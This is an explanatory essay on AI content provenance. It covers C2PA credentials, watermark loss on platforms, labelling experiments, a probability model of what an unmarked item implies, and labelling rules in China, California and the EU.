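AI companies mark text with watermarks. For images, video and audio they also use Content Credentials, which follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Content Credentials are a signed form of metadata, the information that a file holds about itself. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes how they work:

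1. A camera, editing program or AI tool writes a set of statements about the file, such as which device took the picture or whether generative AI changed it.
2. The software calculates a hash, a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters the file.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret key, and a certificate from a recognised authority vouches for the key's owner.
4. Anyone can later run a checking program, called a validator, which recalculates the hash and tests the signature.

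A valid credential shows who signed a file and what they stated about it. It doesn't prove that the content is true, as Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study by Microsoft, which co-founded the coalition. They also note that credentials suit only a few kinds of text, such as PDFs and Office documents. If a consultant copies a chatbot's paragraphs into her report, no credential comes with them.

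The standard also has security flaws. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed it independently and concluded that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism or legal evidence. In one case they describe, Adam Horshack used a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid. Another validator reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. Credentials can also fail when nobody has cheated. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

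The Nikon case matters more for concealment than the Arizona one, because signing an AI image as a photograph gives viewers a false reason to believe it, while stripping a credential only leaves them without information.

### What a credential can reveal about its maker

The human-rights group WITNESS published a report in July 2026 on how governments and others could use Content Credentials for surveillance. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes one of its scenarios. A documentary filmmaker gives her name when she installs her editing software and doesn't know that it attaches her account details to every file she exports. She films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise and sends the clip anonymously to a press-freedom group, but the file includes her name.

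Removing the name might not be enough to hide who made a video. In another scenario, a human-rights organisation signs its ordinary videos openly but leaves its name off footage from a war zone. The same editing tool has signed both, and few people in the region use it, so a government can link the war footage to the organisation. Checking a credential can also leave a record, because some validators contact an outside server, which may log who checked which file and from where.

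WITNESS invented these scenarios to test the design, so they don't show how often people are harmed. The group still supports the technology, and in its *Trustworthy by Design*, Jacobo Castellanos calls provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust". Better design could reduce the danger. For example, *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes ways for a photographer to sign as a member of a news agency without anyone, even the agency, being able to tell which member signed.

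Some of the security flaws come from attempts to protect privacy. The standard lets software leave parts of a file outside the signature's protection so that a photographer can remove her location later. Golaszewski and colleagues used this gap to put a false location into a Google Pixel photo, and the validator they tried displayed it without a warning. They think an extra signature could prevent this forgery while still letting photographers remove their location.

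A person who wants to remove only her name will often remove the AI record too. The standard lets people delete some details separately, but taking a screenshot is easier and removes everything. Viewers then can't distinguish a witness afraid to be named from someone passing off an AI image as a photograph.

### How marks get lost

In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested whether platforms label AI content. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own tools. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

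| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, but even the best missed a third of the content.

Meta's AI tool didn't seem to add Content Credentials in the first place, although Meta sits on the coalition's steering committee. Instead, it recorded the AI origin in a field from an older metadata standard, according to IPTC, the press-industry body that maintains that standard. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. A company's mark can therefore go unread because other companies look elsewhere in the file.

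Other marks disappear on upload. The Washington Post uploaded a marked AI video to eight large platforms, and all eight stripped the marker, according to an excerpt in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube added a warning, in the video's description. Even if a platform reads the mark before stripping it, anyone who downloads the clip and posts it elsewhere will be posting an unmarked file.

Watermarks in the pixels or sound can help, since they survive some of the changes that destroy metadata. *Media Integrity and Authentication* recommends using the two together, so that a platform can use an identifier in the watermark to find the full signed record in an online store. But watermarks can also degrade. According to EBU Spotlight, a site run by European public broadcasters, TikTok is testing a tool that looks for both metadata and watermarks, but warns that the tool may miss content from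 TikTok's own AI tools if the metadata is gone and the watermark has weakened.

The large platforms also require users to declare realistic AI content. This helps when an honest user's file has lost its mark by accident. But someone who removed the mark on purpose is unlikely to declare the content, so in those cases both safeguards usually fail.

### What a missing mark tells a reader

Let a be the share of content made with AI, and m the share of that AI content that stays marked. If no human work carries an AI mark, then:

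**chance that unmarked content is AI-made = a(1 − m) ÷ (a(1 − m) + 1 − a)**

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 images are AI-made and 60% of those keep their marks. That leaves 200 unmarked AI images among 500 human ones, so an unmarked image has a 29% chance (200 in 700) of being AI-made. If 90% keep their marks, only 50 unmarked AI images remain and the chance falls to 9%.

| Share made with AI | Share of it that stays marked | Chance that an unmarked item is AI-made |
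|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 67%, as on LinkedIn and Pinterest | 25% |
| 50% | 60% | 29% |
| 50% | 14%, as on Instagram | 46% |
| 20% | 2.5%, about the rate of disclosure in journals | 19.6% |

In the first four rows, readers would put the chance that AI was used at 50% if nothing were marked. Instagram's labelling rate lowers that only to 46% for an unmarked item. In the journal example, readers who know that AI helped with a fifth of papers would start at 20%, and finding no disclosure in a paper lowers the chance to 19.6%. An author who used no AI gains almost nothing from the lack of a disclosure, because nearly all authors who did use it don't disclose it either.

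These averages can mislead someone who has reason to suspect a particular image. Suppose that 450 of the 500 AI images come from people who don't mind the mark, and 50 from people who want to deceive. If every mark in the larger group survives and every deceiver removes theirs, m is 90% and an unmarked image has only a 9% chance of being AI-made. But all the unmarked AI images come from deceivers. Someone browsing holiday pictures can reasonably rely on the 9%, but a news editor can't when a stranger is pressing her to publish a dramatic photo, because deceivers are more likely than other people to send her such a photo.

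Better marking also increases the benefit of concealment for people who still manage it, because the audience suspects them less. In the earlier model, disclosure leads to a loss of 10 points and exposure to a loss of 20. If the audience puts the chance of unmentioned AI use at 50%, staying silent is the better choice when the chance of exposure is below 33%. If good marking lowers that suspicion to 9%, silence is better up to a 48% chance of exposure. A marking system can offset this only if it also makes exposure more likely.

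### Whether labels make people trust unlabelled content

Experiments suggest that people draw conclusions from a missing label. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU a series of news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made pictures. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on the AI images, and a third saw labels that were sometimes missing or wrong.

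Labels helped people reject slightly more of the false claims shown with AI images (84.9%, compared with 82.1% without labels). But participants who saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims shown with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than participants who saw no labels, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

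They seem to have taken the label to mean that the claim was false, although it described only the picture. An AI drawing can illustrate a true report, just as a genuine photograph of a flood can accompany a false claim about where the flood happened.

The third group's conditions were the closest to those on real platforms, where many AI images have no label. Its members still relied on the labels, and they were worse than the correctly labelled group at rejecting false claims accompanied by AI images. This would help people who hide their AI use. However, the effects were small, and participants judged the posts in a survey, without familiar names or the comments that usually surround a post.

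Earlier research on fact-checking labels found a similar problem, called the implied truth effect. When warnings appear on some false stories, people believe the unlabelled ones more, apparently because they assume someone has checked them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even after participants learn how the labelling works. An AI label doesn't claim that anyone has checked the facts, so the effect may be weaker, but the result is a reason to doubt that explaining the labels would solve the problem.

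Labels can also make people more suspicious in general. The same review describes an experiment in which people read Airbnb profiles written by humans. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only when participants believed that some of the profiles were written by humans and others by AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes Amazon's bookshop as that kind of mixture, where readers can suspect any title because they can't verify who wrote it. Readers may therefore distrust an unlabelled novel by a human author because other people conceal their use of AI.

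Even people who notice a label can draw the wrong conclusion from it. In experiments from 2022 with more than 4,000 people, calling a news story AI-generated lowered trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points whether it was true or false, according to the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business. A politician's aide could exploit this by making a trivial AI edit to an embarrassing but genuine photo, so that platforms label it as AI and viewers dismiss it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* proposes that checking tools show which part of a picture changed, which would expose this trick to anyone who looked.

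### Who carries the duty in China, California and the EU

China's rules cover every step in the provenance chain except whether the audience understands the labels. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025 and apply to text, images, audio and video. California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, and the state amended it on 30 September. TechInformed notes that the act's marking requirements exclude text. The EU's Article 50 includes text but puts most of the burden on makers.

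| Who | China | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the AI tool | Add hidden metadata, and visible labels in many cases | Add a hidden mark to images, video and audio | Add a machine-readable mark, including to text |
| Platform | Look for marks and label content as confirmed, possible or suspected AI | From 2027, read and show provenance data and don't knowingly strip it | No duty to label under Article 50 |
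| User | Declare AI content when publishing it online | No duty to declare under the Act | Professional users label deepfakes and some public-interest text |

China's three kinds of label distinguish levels of evidence that a simple yes-or-no label would hide. A platform that finds a hidden mark labels the content as AI-generated. If it finds no mark but the user declares AI use, it tells viewers that the content may be AI-generated. With neither a mark nor a declaration, a platform that detects other traces of AI labels the content as suspected AI. This last label could catch some people who don't declare their AI use, but it also exposes people who used no AI to a detector's mistakes.

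Users in China can legitimately ask a company for AI output without a visible label. The company may provide it after explaining the user's duty to declare that the content is AI-generated, but it must keep records for at least six months, and those records could help the authorities find the user. The rules also ban maliciously removing labels or providing tools to do so. The chatbot Qingyan adds a disclaimer to text that users copy, according to Caixin Global (2025), but users can easily delete it.

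The State of California's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) relies more on platforms. From January 2027, large platforms must let users inspect provenance data. If platforms comply, this would fix the stripping that the Washington Post found. From 2028, new cameras and phones for sale in the state must mark what they capture by default, as far as technically feasible.

The September amendment, SB 1000, extended the law to AI systems with a million or fewer monthly users. It also stopped requiring providers to offer users an optional visible label, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Tools designed mainly to assist disabled people are exempt until 2029. After that, the hidden mark must record that the tool is assistive technology. Every recording by someone who speaks through an AI voice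 because of a disability could then reveal the disability, the same problem that detailed disclosure forms create for dyslexic job applicants. The law bars the official checking tools from releasing personal information without consent, but it is less clear whether that covers a fact about the tool.

The state also banned deleting digital watermarks, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Bans like this and China's give honest companies a reason to stop selling removal tools, but they will do less to stop a person who takes a screenshot at home.

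### Models that no provider controls

When people use Claude or ChatGPT, the company runs the model and can add a watermark to every answer. The makers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download, so people with suitable hardware can run a copy on their own computer and switch off the watermarking software, or never install it.

*Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) says that the EU's law has almost no practical reach over a malicious person running a modified model privately. Keeping records of who generated what doesn't help either, because no company sees the output. California has tried to act one step earlier. From 2027, websites that offer models for download must not knowingly provide ones that fail to add the required marks. SB 1000 also gives a company that licenses its model 72 hours to respond once it knows that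 a licensee has disabled the marking. These rules may keep marking on for people who never change the default settings, but they can't control what someone does to a file after downloading it. The marking duty also doesn't cover text.

Models that add no mark limit m, the share of AI content that is marked. Suppose that half of all content is AI-made, providers' marks survive 90% of the time, and 30% of AI content comes from models that add no mark. Then only 63% of AI content is marked, and an unmarked item has a 27% chance of being AI-made, compared with 9% if every model added marks. Even perfect watermarks from the large companies would only lower that chance to 23%.

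The 30% figure is invented, but people who want to conceal AI use have the most reason to switch to models that don't watermark their output, and they don't need the best one. A student with a watermarked essay from a leading chatbot can remove most of the watermark by having a much weaker model on her laptop reword it.

### Marking by default

Marking files by default takes no effort from users, which is its main advantage over declarations. People who would forget to fill in a form still produce marked files, so default marking reduces concealment that comes from laziness or ignorance. But users must accept a mark that they may not want and can't inspect.

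Default marking would be easier to accept if the mark contained only facts about the tool. An image can carry the label "made with this AI model" without its maker's name, location or account number. California follows this idea by separating data about systems from data about people, and WITNESS's filmmaker would have been safer if her software had done the same. Even then, default marking works better for sorting large amounts of ordinary content than for catching someone who wants to deceive.

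### Proof of human origin

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has proposed "fingerprinting real media" instead of chasing AI content. *Dream machine* (2026) describes how this could work, with a signature that starts in the camera and continues through editing and upload. An honest photographer could then prove that her photo came from a camera, which she can't do by leaving off an AI label. Open-weight models would also matter less, because their images would lack the signature.

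This places the heaviest burden on people who have never used AI. They need recent equipment and compatible software, and they have to keep a record of their work through every step. If viewers come to expect the record, they will distrust anyone who lacks it, including a witness with an old phone or an activist who removed it for safety. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that removing metadata would stop being useful only if people treated its absence as suspicious, which would require provenance tools on all content, including human work. In a system that marks only AI, by contrast, a missing mark suggests human work.

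The Nikon case also shows that a camera can sign a fake image. Young and colleagues therefore want the signing to happen in a protected part of the camera's hardware. Writing has no equivalent of a camera, because a record of keystrokes can't show where the words came from.

### Checking the work instead of its source

Chris Rudge spotted the invented book in Deloitte's report without a watermark, because he knew the supposed author. Checking the content in this way works on text from any model, watermarked or not, and on human errors. It would also help with the false claims next to genuine photographs that misled participants in the labelling experiment.

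Writers have to keep their sources, data and tests ready for inspection and be able to explain what they submit. Most can do this without revealing whether they used AI, so the disclosure penalty gives them little reason to hide anything. But someone has to check the work, and the SODA conference's overloaded reviewers couldn't read every proof, just as social media users won't investigate every post. Checking also can't settle whether a student wrote her own essay.

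### Confining disclosure to high-stakes uses

A rule could require disclosure only where a hidden AI origin could do serious harm, such as in a realistic video of a candidate or in AI-generated data for a drug trial. Most users would have nothing to declare. The few who did would have to give more detail and accept some checking, which is practical for an authority with hundreds of cases to examine rather than millions.

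Research on labels gives this some support. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews work that compared labels about how content was made with labels about its potential to mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. Labels about harm, alone or combined with AI labels, did more to discourage people from sharing misinformation. However, someone has to decide which posts are harmful, and that is much more open to dispute than whether a file came from an AI tool.

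A narrow rule also depends on readers knowing what it covers. Not mentioning AI in a drug trial report would amount to stating that no AI had generated the data, while not mentioning it in an ordinary blog post would mean nothing, because disclosure wasn't required there. Readers may not make this distinction, since the implied truth effect persisted after people were told how the labels worked. The rule would at least give a regulator a specific false statement to punish if a trial had concealed AI-generated data.
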